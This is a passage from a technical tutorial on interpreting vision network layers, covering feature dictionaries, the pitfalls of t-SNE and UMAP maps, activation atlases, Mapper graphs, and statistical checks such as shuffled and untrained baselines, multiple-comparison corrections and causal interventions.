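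A result that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* helps explain the tiling. A single ReLU feature, which is active on one side of a flat boundary, can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can. For example, if 12 orientations are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the feature max(0, cos θ − 0.9) is active only for the orientation at 0 degrees. Twelve such features, one per orientation, can therefore tile the circle.

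A feature for "a curve of any orientation" may be impossible. If the activations for curves of different orientations form a circle around the activation for "no curve", no straight line separates the circle from its centre. Requiring several ReLU features to be active together doesn't help, because the region where they are all active has no holes, so it includes the centre if it includes the whole circle. A single feature can detect every curve if all curves also raise the activations in some shared direction.

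Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, avoid the problem by giving each concept a block of several directions. Their method reconstructs an activation as

$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g$$

where $D_g$ contains the directions of block *g* and $z_g$ their strengths, which can have either sign. In two of its three versions, *S* contains the *k* blocks with the longest lists of strengths, measured by $\lVert z_g\rVert$. This length shows whether the concept is present, and the individual strengths show which variant it is. On the circle, all orientations have the same length and "no curve" has length zero.

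Fel and colleagues tested the method on InceptionV1. One block of 16 directions remained active for curves of every orientation, whereas the channels and the features from Gorton's approach each covered a narrow range. As an artificial curve rotated, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, which they broke down into regular waves:

$$m(\theta)\approx\sum_{\omega}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

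The wave that repeats once per full turn accounted for 59% of the variance, the one that repeats twice for 18%, and the one that repeats three times for 12%. The second wave has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues suggest that some channels respond to both orientations because they detect the second wave. Each wave takes up to two dimensions, so describing 89% of the variance can require six dimensions even though only one angle changes.

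The concentration in three waves is more informative than the breakdown itself, since any closed loop can be broken down into enough waves. Fel and colleagues report that this concentration is far from what a random baseline gives. They conclude that the many separate curve features are an artefact of ordinary SAEs and not a property of the network. This is plausible for the SAE features, since an SAE would tile the loop whether or not the network did, but less convincing for the channels, which also tile the range of orientations. The network applies ReLU to each channel, and the next layer takes its input from the channels, so their division of the range is part of how the network computes.

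Most of the evidence for blocks in general comes from other data. In synthetic mixtures of known curved surfaces, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each part, compared with about 53% for a Top-K SAE, but these mixtures have exactly the structure the method assumes. On DINOv3, a vision transformer, blocks described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did, partly because there are fewer items to specify. Choosing 4 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 35 bits, while choosing 16 single directions out of 4,000 takes about 147. The best blocks had two to four directions, and larger blocks still used only about three dimensions on average.

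The evidence from convolutional networks is limited to one block, fitted to a well-studied family of curve channels. Curves were a good test because researchers already knew the answer and could draw stimuli at any angle. In deeper layers, nobody knows in advance which concepts vary continuously, and a flexible block could combine two unrelated subjects as easily as the orientations of a curve.

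## How far can a two-dimensional map of a layer be trusted?

Scores, groups and dictionaries all produce long lists for a wide layer that someone has to read. A two-dimensional map turns such a list into a picture in which similar items lie close together. For a layer with 512 channels, the map usually has to distort some distances, because 513 points can all be equally far from each other in 512 dimensions but only three can on a plane.

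The meaning of distance on the map depends on what the points represent. If they are image patches, the rows of the activation matrix, two points are close when the patches activate the channels similarly. If they are channels, the matrix's columns, two points are close when the same patches activate both channels. A large cluster of dog faces on a map of patches may only reflect the many dog photographs in ImageNet, whereas a large cluster on a map of channels means the layer has many similar detectors.

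### How t-SNE places the points

PCA can draw a map by using its first two components as axes, but this leaves out the variance along all the others. Most maps of layers instead use t-SNE or UMAP, which mainly try to keep near neighbours near. *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (2022) describes t-SNE as constructing a probability distribution over pairs of points. It starts by turning the distances $d_{ij}$ from each point *i* into probabilities:

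$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{l\ne i}e^{-d_{il}^2/2\sigma_i^2}},\qquad \text{loss}=\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\,\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The pair's probability $p_{ij}$ is the average of $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$, divided by the number of points. On the map, $q_{ij}$ is proportional to 1/(1 + *r*²), where *r* is the distance between the two dots. The algorithm places the dots at random or PCA positions, then moves them step by step to lower the loss.

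The user sets the perplexity, a soft count of neighbours equal to 2 raised to the entropy of a point's probabilities in bits. Suppose a point has three others at distances 1, 1 and 3. With σ = 1, their probabilities are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the perplexity is 2.1, so the point at distance 3 hardly counts. The algorithm finds the σ for each point that gives the chosen perplexity. A higher perplexity gives more weight to distant points.

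The loss heavily penalises separating two true neighbours, because $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ small. It penalises placing two points close together when they are not neighbours only indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1 and any similarity assigned to such a pair leaves less for true neighbours.

### How UMAP places the points

*UMAP* (2018) describes an algorithm that first builds a graph and then draws it:

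1. Find the *k* nearest neighbours of each point in the layer.
2. Give the link from point *i* to neighbour *j* the weight $\exp(-(d_{ij}-\rho_i)/\sigma_i)$, where $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. Choose $\sigma_i$ so that the point's weights add up to log₂ *k*.
3. If a link has weight *a* in one direction and *b* in the other, merge them into *a* + *b* − *ab*.
4. Calculate starting positions from the graph's eigenvectors, as in spectral clustering.
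5. Repeatedly pull linked points together and push randomly sampled points apart, in ever smaller steps.

With *k* = 4, the weights must add up to 2. If the neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 2 and 3, their weights are 1, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.17.

*Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) shows that these weights can be read as probabilities. Each point draws a random radius and links to every point within it, and the merged weight for two points is the probability that at least one links to the other. UMAP's loss follows if all links are independent, but in this reading they aren't, because a radius that includes a point's fourth-nearest neighbour also includes the first three.

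The last step reduces a cross-entropy between the graph's weights *v* and the map's similarities *w*:

$$\sum_{i\ne j}\; v_{ij}\ln\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}}+(1-v_{ij})\ln\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+a\,r_{ij}^{2b}}$$

*Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) explains that the first term attracts linked points and the second repels unlinked ones. The constants *a* and *b* depend on a setting called min-dist, which controls how tightly points can pack on the map.

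### Distances, sizes and gaps

The distance between clusters on a UMAP map can carry little meaning. Suppose a layer's activations form two groups of 100 patches, and every patch's 15 nearest neighbours belong to its own group. UMAP's graph then has no links between the groups, whether they are 10 units apart or 1,000. The layout depends on the graph, so the distance between the two clusters on the map can't show how far apart the groups really are. *UMAP* warns that the starting positions need special care when the graph is disconnected like this. With the default constants, *a* ≈ 1.929 and *b* ≈ 0.7915, moving two unlinked dots from 1 unit apart to 10 lowers their contribution to the loss from 0.42 to 0.013. Moving them to 20 lowers it by only another 0.009, so the loss does little to favour any particular distance.

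Cluster size on the map is also unreliable. If the four neighbours above were at distances 10, 20, 20 and 30, $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ would grow tenfold and the weights would stay the same. A tight group and one ten times as wide therefore produce the same graph. t-SNE also adjusts σ to the local spacing, with much the same effect. Because the nearest neighbour always gets weight 1, even an outlier far from everything is connected to some group with full weight.

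A gap in the map may come from the sample. If a dataset has many cars seen from the front and from the side but few from angles in between, the neighbour lists may not connect the two groups. The map then shows two separate clusters even though the layer's response changes smoothly from one view to the other.

The settings can create or remove such islands. According to *UMAP*, a small *k* captures fine detail but tends to break the data into many pieces, while a large *k* captures the overall structure but averages out the detail. Low min-dist values produce dense clumps and high ones spread them out, even though the layer is unchanged. Random starting positions can also change the arrangement, and *UMAP* recommends starting from eigenvectors, partly because this is more stable.

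### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped patches in InceptionV1. They ran a million ImageNet images through the network, kept the activations at one random position per image, away from the edges, and used UMAP to place them on a plane. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and synthesised an image for each average. They also labelled each cell with the class it most supports, according to attribution.

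In layer mixed4c, animal heads lie in one corner, followed by fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and water. Sand and water are separate there but seem to fuse in mixed5b, where one cell shows both. Animals and people share a vague area in mixed4a but are separate by mixed4b. These observations come from comparing maps by eye. The atlases have no common orientation, so similar features appear in unrelated places in different layers.

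The strongest evidence came from comparing two classes. In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", one cell on the shark side resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching of a baseball. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the classification to great white shark. Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images, and the classification switched to the intended class about two times in five. This is good evidence that the network confuses these features, but it hardly depends on the projection, because t-SNE arranged only the vertical axis of the comparison plot. The horizontal axis was the difference in attribution between the two classes. Carter and colleagues also note that many comparisons yield no such patch and that they tested only one network.

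Averaging the activations in a cell can produce an image of something that the layer never represents. Suppose a projection error puts the activations (6, 0, 0), for fur, and (0, 6, 0), for carpet, in one cell. Their average is (3, 3, 0), which neither patch produced, but the optimiser will synthesise an image for it, perhaps a convincing furry carpet. If the cell holds 90 fur patches and ten carpet patches, the average is (5.4, 0.6, 0) and the carpet practically disappears. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) raises this objection to atlases.

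Carter and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a grid of the wrong size can hide features. They also tried clustering the activations directly, including with k-means, which is designed to place its centres close to real activations. They preferred the atlas because the images from the clusters were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". Image quality is a reasonable basis for choosing a browsing tool, but a clear image of an average is poor evidence that the average is meaningful.

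The same caution applies to paths across an atlas. One path in mixed4c seems to run from a single person to a crowd. Carter and colleagues note that this path is smooth on the map, but that they don't necessarily know how it runs through the original space.

### Summit

Each point on the map in *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each image, the tool takes each channel's maximum activation and records the strongest channels, in order, as long as their sum stays within 3% of the layer's total. If the top four channels hold 1.2%, 1.0%, 0.7% and 0.5%, it records the first three, which add up to 2.9%. It then counts how many images in each class had each channel recorded, and UMAP places the classes using these counts.

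A second calculation estimates how channels influence each other. The tool convolves each input channel with its kernel slice, takes the maximum of the result, and records the five most influential inputs for each output channel. It combines both sets of counts into a graph for each class and keeps the most important channels.

The early layers of InceptionV1 contributed detectors of fingers, hands and people to the class "tench", a kind of fish, because most of its training images show a person holding the fish. Fish detectors first appeared in mixed4d. Hohman and colleagues found no people detectors for the lionfish, which people are unlikely to hold because it has venomous spines. This comparison is sensible, but removing the hands from tench photographs would test their importance more directly.

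Using the tool, Hohman and colleagues also found five channels that responded strongly regardless of the image, including one that responded to the image's frame. They removed these channels and repeated the analysis. Channels with arbitrarily large weights could distort the counts in the same way, because the method compares raw activations across channels.

On Summit's map, the class "horsecart" starts among machines such as harvesters, moves to animals such as oxen in the middle layers and returns to machines at the end. Summit starts each layer's layout from the previous one to make such moves visible, so a class may stay in place partly because it started there. Users can check this in the sidebar, which ranks classes by the cosine similarity of their original counts, without the projection.

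### Maps of channels

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) place channels on the map instead of patches, imitating neuroscientists' coloured maps of brain activity. They describe each channel by its average activation map for every class, minus its average map over all classes. They then colour the same layout separately for each class, with red for channels above their overall average and blue for those below.

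They compared 11 layouts. The first five were made with PCA, t-SNE, UMAP, a graph of the most similar channels, and a self-organising map, which trains a grid of units so that neighbours respond alike. The sixth used particle swarm optimisation, which moves the channels under forces that group similar ones and spread all of them evenly. The last five each started from one of the first five and used only the spreading force.

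Colours fill the gaps between dots, so in the t-SNE layout a few active channels surrounded by empty space became a large red region, which wrongly suggested that most channels were active. The spreading step corrects this by spacing the dots evenly, which makes a region's area roughly proportional to its number of channels but also removes any real gaps.

Krug and colleagues rated the pictures with four measures: how much a picture changed when blurred, how much it changed when shrunk and enlarged, the number of coloured regions, and their average size. They considered a picture good if it changed little and had a few large regions. They tested the six layouts with even spacing, plus a random baseline, on small networks trained on handwritten digits, repeating each layout 100 times.

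| Layer tested | Best layouts | Weak layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 128 units | UMAP or t-SNE, then spreading | Random start, with or without the grouping force |
| First convolutional layer, 128 channels | UMAP, then spreading, on all four measures | Random start with the grouping force |

t-SNE with spreading did well in the fully connected network, but in the convolutional layer it often did worse than PCA with spreading.

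All four measures assess how the map looks, and none directly checks whether the channels most similar to a given channel are placed near it. A blotchy map can, however, reveal that dissimilar channels are side by side. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, Krug (2024) added a fifth measure that rewards large regions with simple outlines, and tested the measures on hand-made maps of good and bad quality. Krug still judged quality by how easily a person could read the map.

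### Mapper graphs

Rathore and colleagues avoid the plane when grouping activations. Their tool, TopoAct, uses a method called Mapper:

1. Calculate one number for each activation vector, called the lens.
2. Divide the range of the lens into overlapping intervals.
3. Cluster the vectors in each interval separately, using their distances in the layer.
4. Draw a node for each cluster, and link two nodes if their clusters share vectors.

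They demonstrate it on a noisy circle, whose shape is known. The lens is each point's distance from the lowest point, divided into three intervals with 30% overlap. The nearest interval contains one arc at the bottom, the middle one contains separate arcs on the left and right, and the furthest contains one arc at the top. The four clusters link into a loop, which is the correct shape.

However, the result depends on the lens. If the lens were distance from the circle's centre, the intervals would cut the band of points into thin concentric rings, and Mapper would draw a chain with no loop. TopoAct uses the length of the activation vector as its lens. If rotating a curve hardly changes that length, TopoAct could miss the loop of curve orientations in InceptionV1.

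For InceptionV1, Rathore and colleagues took one random position from each of 300,000 images. They used 70 intervals with 20%, 30% or 50% overlap, and clustered with DBSCAN, which joins points in dense regions and treats isolated ones as outliers. They counted a region as dense if it had at least five points within a distance ε. They either fixed ε at 1,000 or adapted it to each layer, with adapted values ranging from 260 in mixed5b to 1,750 in mixed4a.

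In mixed4c, one cluster of 381 activations branched into animal legs on one side and human faces on the other. Its top classes were rugby balls, Indian elephants and wigs, which is consistent with a mix of legs and faces. The same activations were scattered across a t-SNE map with perplexity 50 and a UMAP map with 20 neighbours. To check the branches, Rathore and colleagues applied PCA to about 86,000 activations from the surrounding region, and the branch points separated from their neighbours. PCA on all 300,000 activations had not shown this structure.

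This supports the claim that the map scattered activations that are close in the layer. It is weaker evidence for the branching, since clustering had already selected compact groups of points. Mapper also has many settings. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, the branches for horses and deer come from a graph with 40 intervals and 20% overlap, and those for frogs and cats come from one with 100 intervals and 40% overlap. Rathore and colleagues warn that users may adjust the settings until they see what they want. TopoAct also averages activations to illustrate each cluster, and one cluster's average in mixed4d was an unclear mixture of foxes, cats and hogs. Clustering in the original space therefore reduces the averaging problem but does not remove it.

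### Checking a map against the layer

The most direct check compares each point's neighbours before and after projection. If $N_k(i)$ contains the *k* nearest neighbours of point *i* in the layer and $M_k(i)$ those on the map, the average share preserved among *n* points is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|}{k}$$

If a patch's nearest neighbours are A, B, C and D in the layer but A, B, E and F on the map, its score is 50%, because the map keeps two of the four. Random placement would give an average score of about *k*/*n*, which is 0.007% for *k* = 20 neighbours among *n* = 300,000 points, so a score of 10% is far above chance even though nine out of ten neighbours are wrong. Colouring each dot by its score shows which regions are unreliable. Larger values of *k* are also worth trying, because a map can preserve the nearest 20 neighbours well and still misplace whole clusters.

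Other impressions need their own calculations.

| Impression from the map | Check in the layer's own space |
|---|---|
| Two clusters are far apart | Compare the average distance between their members with that of other pairs of clusters |
| One cluster is more compact | Compare the average distances within the clusters |
| A gap separates two groups | Collect images of intermediate cases and see where their activations fall |
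| A path changes smoothly | Calculate the distances between successive cell averages |
| A cell shows one subject | Calculate the cosine between the cell's average and each member |

In the fur and carpet example, the last check gives 0.71 for both patches, compared with 1 for a cell whose members all point in the same direction.

A map of channels is easy to check in full, because even a wide layer has few enough pairs of channels that the analyst can list each channel's most correlated partners. The analyst can then look up these partners whenever two dots seem close. The lists depend on the images used, but not on the projection's settings or random start.

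## How can real structure be told from an artefact of the method?

A map can reproduce a layer's distances perfectly and still show structure that has nothing to do with what the network learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain whose signals significantly predicted the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that analyses of neural networks fail in similar ways. In its demonstration, BERT, a language model, was given random weights, yet several principal components of its activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews at the usual 5% significance level.

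The salmon result came from running many tests without correcting for their number. Other artefacts have other causes, so an analyst needs several checks.

| Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained network and on shuffled activations | The structure comes from the architecture, the images or the method |
| Repeat it on resampled images | The groups depend on which images were in the sample |
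| Retrain from another seed and match the channels | The finding holds for only one copy of the network |
| Correct for the number of tests and confirm on new images | The finding is a coincidence among many comparisons |
| Intervene, and compare with random groups | The network doesn't use the pattern |

### Untrained networks and shuffled activations

The simplest null model shuffles each channel's column of the activation matrix separately. Every channel keeps its mean, variance and fraction of zeros, but any relationship between channels disappears. Any clusters found in the shuffled data therefore come from the method or from chance. Among 512 unrelated, normally distributed channels, the highest of the 130,816 correlations over 1,000 images will typically be about 0.14, so a correlation of that size between two channels is not evidence that they belong to a group.

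If the matrix has one row per position, the analyst should move whole activation maps between images instead of shuffling single values. This keeps the maps smooth. It also keeps two border channels correlated, which shows that their similarity comes from position, not image content.

If a structure has score *T*, such as an average silhouette, and $T_b$ is the score for shuffle *b* out of *B*, then

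$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\;T_b\ge T\}}{1+B}$$

With 99 shuffles, none of which reaches the real score, *p* is 0.01.

Shuffled activations are an easy baseline to beat, because even random filters produce correlated channels when they receive the same input. An untrained network is a stricter baseline, because it keeps the architecture and the images and removes only what training added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that correcting for multiple tests would remove the BERT artefact. Results that are far above chance but no better than those from a randomised network are harder to deal with. The paper also suggests narrower controls, such as randomising one block of layers. If randomising only one layer's weights leaves its clusters equally clear, the clusters probably reflect the layer's input.

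The untrained baseline also shows that a similarity score can be well above zero even when one of the networks has learned nothing. Bures similarity is one measure of how alike two networks' activations are, and *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a score of 0.383 between a trained GoogLeNet and one with random weights. An analyst who expected zero would mistake this for a partial match.

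In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained convolutional network resembled the early human visual areas V1 and V2 more closely than trained networks did, but it had the lowest score in a later area that responds to objects. Trained channels may therefore have learned a lot even if they score no better than untrained ones on a particular measure.

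### Do the groups survive other images?

An analyst can check whether clusters depend on the sample by splitting the images at random into two halves, clustering the channels on each half and comparing the results. Two clusterings agree about a pair of channels if both put the pair in the same group or both put it in different groups. The share of pairs on which they agree, called the Rand index, is misleadingly high when there are many groups. Two random divisions of 512 channels into 60 groups of about equal size agree on about 97% of pairs, because both separate nearly all of them.

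The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this. Let *P* and *Q* be the numbers of pairs that the first and second clusterings put together, *S* the number that both put together, and *n* the number of channels. Then

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-E},\qquad E=\frac{PQ}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *E* is the expected value of *S* if the groups kept their sizes but their members were chosen at random. The ARI is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones. Suppose clustering six channels on one half of the images gives {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and clustering them on the other half gives {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Then *P* = 6, *Q* = 7, *S* = 4 and *E* = 42/15 = 2.8, so the ARI is 1.2/3.7 = 0.32, compared with 0.67 for the unadjusted index.

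A layer with a low ARI may still contain one stable group, so it helps to count how often each pair within a group stays together over many random halves.

Stability is necessary but is little evidence of real structure by itself, since k-means would divide an even continuum of channels at about the same place every time. A description that says nothing useful, such as one that puts all channels in a single group, can also be perfectly stable. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a similar example from physics, a model that maps every state of a system to zero. The model predicts its own future without error, and it passed a self-consistency check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

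Resampling one dataset also preserves that dataset's biases. Detectors of wheels and car windows will be correlated in every half of ImageNet, so the analyst should also try a different collection. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* with 162 models, 99 of them convolutional. They ranked the models by how consistently their dimensions recur in other models. The ranking largely held when they replaced centred photographs of objects with cluttered scenes, with a correlation of 0.81.

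Repeating training with new seeds does not show whether a result holds for new images. In the comparison with the human visual system, five seeds per training method gave nearly identical scores in the highest visual area tested. The uncertainty from the choice of images was much larger, and too large to tell whether the methods differed.

### Do the channels recur in another network?

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and training data can end up with different channels. The order of the channels is also arbitrary, so channel 217 in one network need not correspond to channel 217 in the other. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) therefore matched channels by how strongly their activations correlated on the same images. They used four networks similar to AlexNet, trained from different seeds, all with about 59% accuracy on ImageNet.

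Semi-matching pairs each channel in one network with its most correlated counterpart in the other, even if several channels share the same counterpart. One-to-one matching uses each counterpart only once and maximises the total correlation. If the first network has two snout detectors and the second has one, semi-matching pairs both with that one, while one-to-one matching pairs one of them with an unrelated channel.

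The share of channels with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. In the fourth layer, only about 31 of the 384 channels had such a match.

Some of the missing channels may recur as combinations of channels in the other network. In the first layer, a weighted sum of about five channels from one network, on average, predicted each channel of the other fairly well. In the second layer, two or three were enough. Li and colleagues conclude that groups of channels in different networks span similar subspaces but divide them differently. In deeper layers, the predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of channels, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why.

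*Convergent Learning* shows how much trained networks have in common, but we need an untrained baseline to tell how much of this comes from training. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) provides one for ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. Except at the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones. This may be because random filters mostly respond to the same simple properties, such as brightness. A moderate correlation between matched channels is therefore weak evidence that training led both networks to the same detector.

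Brown and colleagues also found that making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed the average matched correlation. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) reports that wider models learn more similar representations. Both findings can be true, because two layers can contain the same information in different channels. The choice of channels still matters, since retraining could not undo a random rotation. Giving two ConvNeXt networks the same frozen early blocks made their later channels match much better, so early layers seem to influence which channels form later.

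More recent work supports recurrence somewhat more. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites large comparisons of vision networks in which matching scores for individual channels were clearly above chance. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues, because scoring above chance is easier than scoring higher than an untrained pair.

One test is whether a structure recurs across models. Mahner and colleagues described each model's penultimate layer by 50 non-negative dimensions and matched these one to one between models. They shuffled the images to estimate the level of matching expected by chance, and untrained networks scored near the bottom of the scale. People found no theme in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. But how strongly a dimension recurred was almost unrelated to its importance for reconstructing the model's own similarity structure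 (correlation 0.01). A channel that appears in only one network may therefore be hard to name but still matter in that network. These dimensions are combinations of channels, so the percentages may differ for single channels.

Features that match in their activations also don't necessarily have the same effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different seeds on DINOv2, a vision transformer. Depending on the setting, between 54 and 356 of 512 matched feature pairs passed a test of whether an ablation carries over from one SAE to another. None of 4,608 randomly re-paired features passed.

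### Half a million comparisons

Testing every pairing of 512 channels and 1,000 classes takes 512,000 tests. If no channel were associated with any class, a 5% threshold would still produce about 25,600 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000001 here. The correction makes even one false positive unlikely but misses many real associations.

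Controlling the false discovery rate is a compromise. It limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works as follows for *m* tests and a rate of *q*:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*.
3. Accept the first *k* results.

Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.3, and *q* is 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first three results. A Bonferroni correction would accept one, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would accept four. If 10,000 of the 512,000 comparisons passed, at most about 500 of them would be false on average. This guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence. A version that works under any form of dependence has limits about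 14 times lower for 512,000 tests.

Hod and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct their tests of channel clusters for multiple comparisons. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) shows how much such a correction can change the results. It compared trained and randomly weighted language models by their similarity to human brain activity. Three of the eight comparisons had p-values between 0.016 and 0.027. Holm's method, a slightly less strict variant of the Bonferroni correction, raised them to at least 0.145, so none was significant.

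An association can pass a correction for multiple comparisons and still be too weak to be useful. Across 50,000 independent images, a correlation of 0.02 has a p-value below 0.00001 but explains only 0.04% of the variance.

Corrections also don't cover a group of channels that the analyst selected and tested on the same images. Suppose none of 512 channels has anything to do with dogs, and the analyst picks the ten that correlate most with the label "dog" on 100 images. Their correlations will average about 0.24 by chance. The ten channels' mean activation will correlate with the label at about 0.6, because averaging reduces their unrelated noise. On 100 new images, the expected correlation between that mean and the label is zero.

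The group therefore needs confirmation on data that was not used to find it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* split the text for its language-model SAEs into three sets, using 60% to train the SAEs, 20% to label their features and 20% to test the labels by ablation.

### Intervening on a group

A group of channels that is stable, recurs and predicts the label on new images might still have no effect on the network's output. To test for an effect, the analyst ablates or alters the group and measures how much the output changes. The analyst should compare this change with the change from doing the same to random groups from the same layer, with the same number of channels and similar activity, because removing ten strongly active channels usually changes the output more than removing ten nearly dead ones.

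*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows why this step is useful. Its features passed a test of being far more active on a particular word than on text in general, and all 16 artificial null features failed it. Yet ablation supported the label for only 45% of the features that passed, compared with 0.5% of control features with matched activity. The labels contained real information, but more than half were unconfirmed. Some of those may be correct, since ablation can miss small effects.

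Ablating a group of channels, like ablating a single channel, can miss an effect when channels outside the group carry the same signal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. An analyst who finds no effect should also ablate the channels outside the group that correlate most with it.

The opposite error occurs when an ablation pushes activations outside their normal range. Suppose channels *a* and *b* have equal values on every image. The outputs *a*, *b* and 10*a* − 9*b* are then identical on all the data. If both channels are at 2 and the analyst sets *a* to zero, these outputs change by −2, 0 and −20. The analyst could not have predicted from the recorded activations which of these changes would occur.

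Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an edit moves the activations in a direction in which the data never vary, no statistic computed from the observed activations and outputs can determine the edit's effect. In their language-model experiments, nearly all of the typical edit lay outside the span of the observed differences. But each group had at most eleven prompts, so a larger sample would cover more directions.

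Replacing a channel's activations with their average, or with its activations on another image, is usually safer than setting them to zero. Both replacements keep the channel within its range, although its combination with the other channels may still be unusual.

### Eleven channels in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, applied such interventions to a network with 15 convolutional layers. The network was trained by reinforcement learning to guide an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

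One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels on a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that were active at the cheese's location. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels represent only the cheese's location, this should change the agent's behaviour only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, they checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they were the same.

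They also compared the 11 channels with 11 chosen at random by measuring the average change in the agent's move probabilities over all free squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese made a difference of 0.38 percentage points for the cheese channels and almost none for the random ones, which supports the hypothesis. But the cheese channels also had a larger effect than the random ones when the cheese was in the same place. They may carry other information, or they may be more influential. Matching the random channels by activity would help distinguish these explanations.

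In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. Setting one position in channel 55 to 5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 for channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The score is an average per move, not a success rate, so an agent scoring 0.647 would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time.

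Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Mini and colleagues also tuned the size of the edits to improve the result, so the scores may be slightly too high.

The edit is still more informative than an ablation, because it tests what the channels represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) illustrates the difference with face-selective neurons in the brain. Disabling or stimulating these neurons showed that they contribute to recognising faces, but not what they compute. In the maze, the agent often went where the hypothesis predicted it would.

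### A protocol for one layer

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a 512-channel layer contains a group of snout detectors that the network uses to recognise dogs. The numbers below are reasonable choices, not fixed rules.

1. **Collect the activations.** Divide 30,000 images into three sets of 10,000. On the first set, record each channel's maximum per image and leave out dead channels. Stop and check the data if Pearson and rank correlations give very different groups, since a few extreme images may be responsible.
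2. **Cluster and shuffle.** Cluster the channels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the number of groups, on 99 shuffled copies. Stop if five or more copies score as well as the real data, because *p* is then above 0.05.
3. **Try untrained networks.** Analyse 19 copies with different random weights, after recalculating any batch normalisation statistics on real images. Stop if the trained layer doesn't score higher than all of them, because there is then no good evidence that training produced the groups.
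4. **Resample the images.** Cluster the channels on 100 random halves of the first set. Stop if the members of the snout group often separate.
5. **Label the groups on the second set.** With 60 groups and 1,000 classes there are 60,000 comparisons, so apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Photographs of snouts without dogs, such as foxes and bears, help to separate the snout from the rest of the dog. Stop if the association disappears or is too weak to be useful.
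6. **Retrain from another seed.** Look for channels, or small combinations of channels, that match the group better than they do in an untrained pair. If there are none, stop generalising to other networks and continue with a claim about this one.
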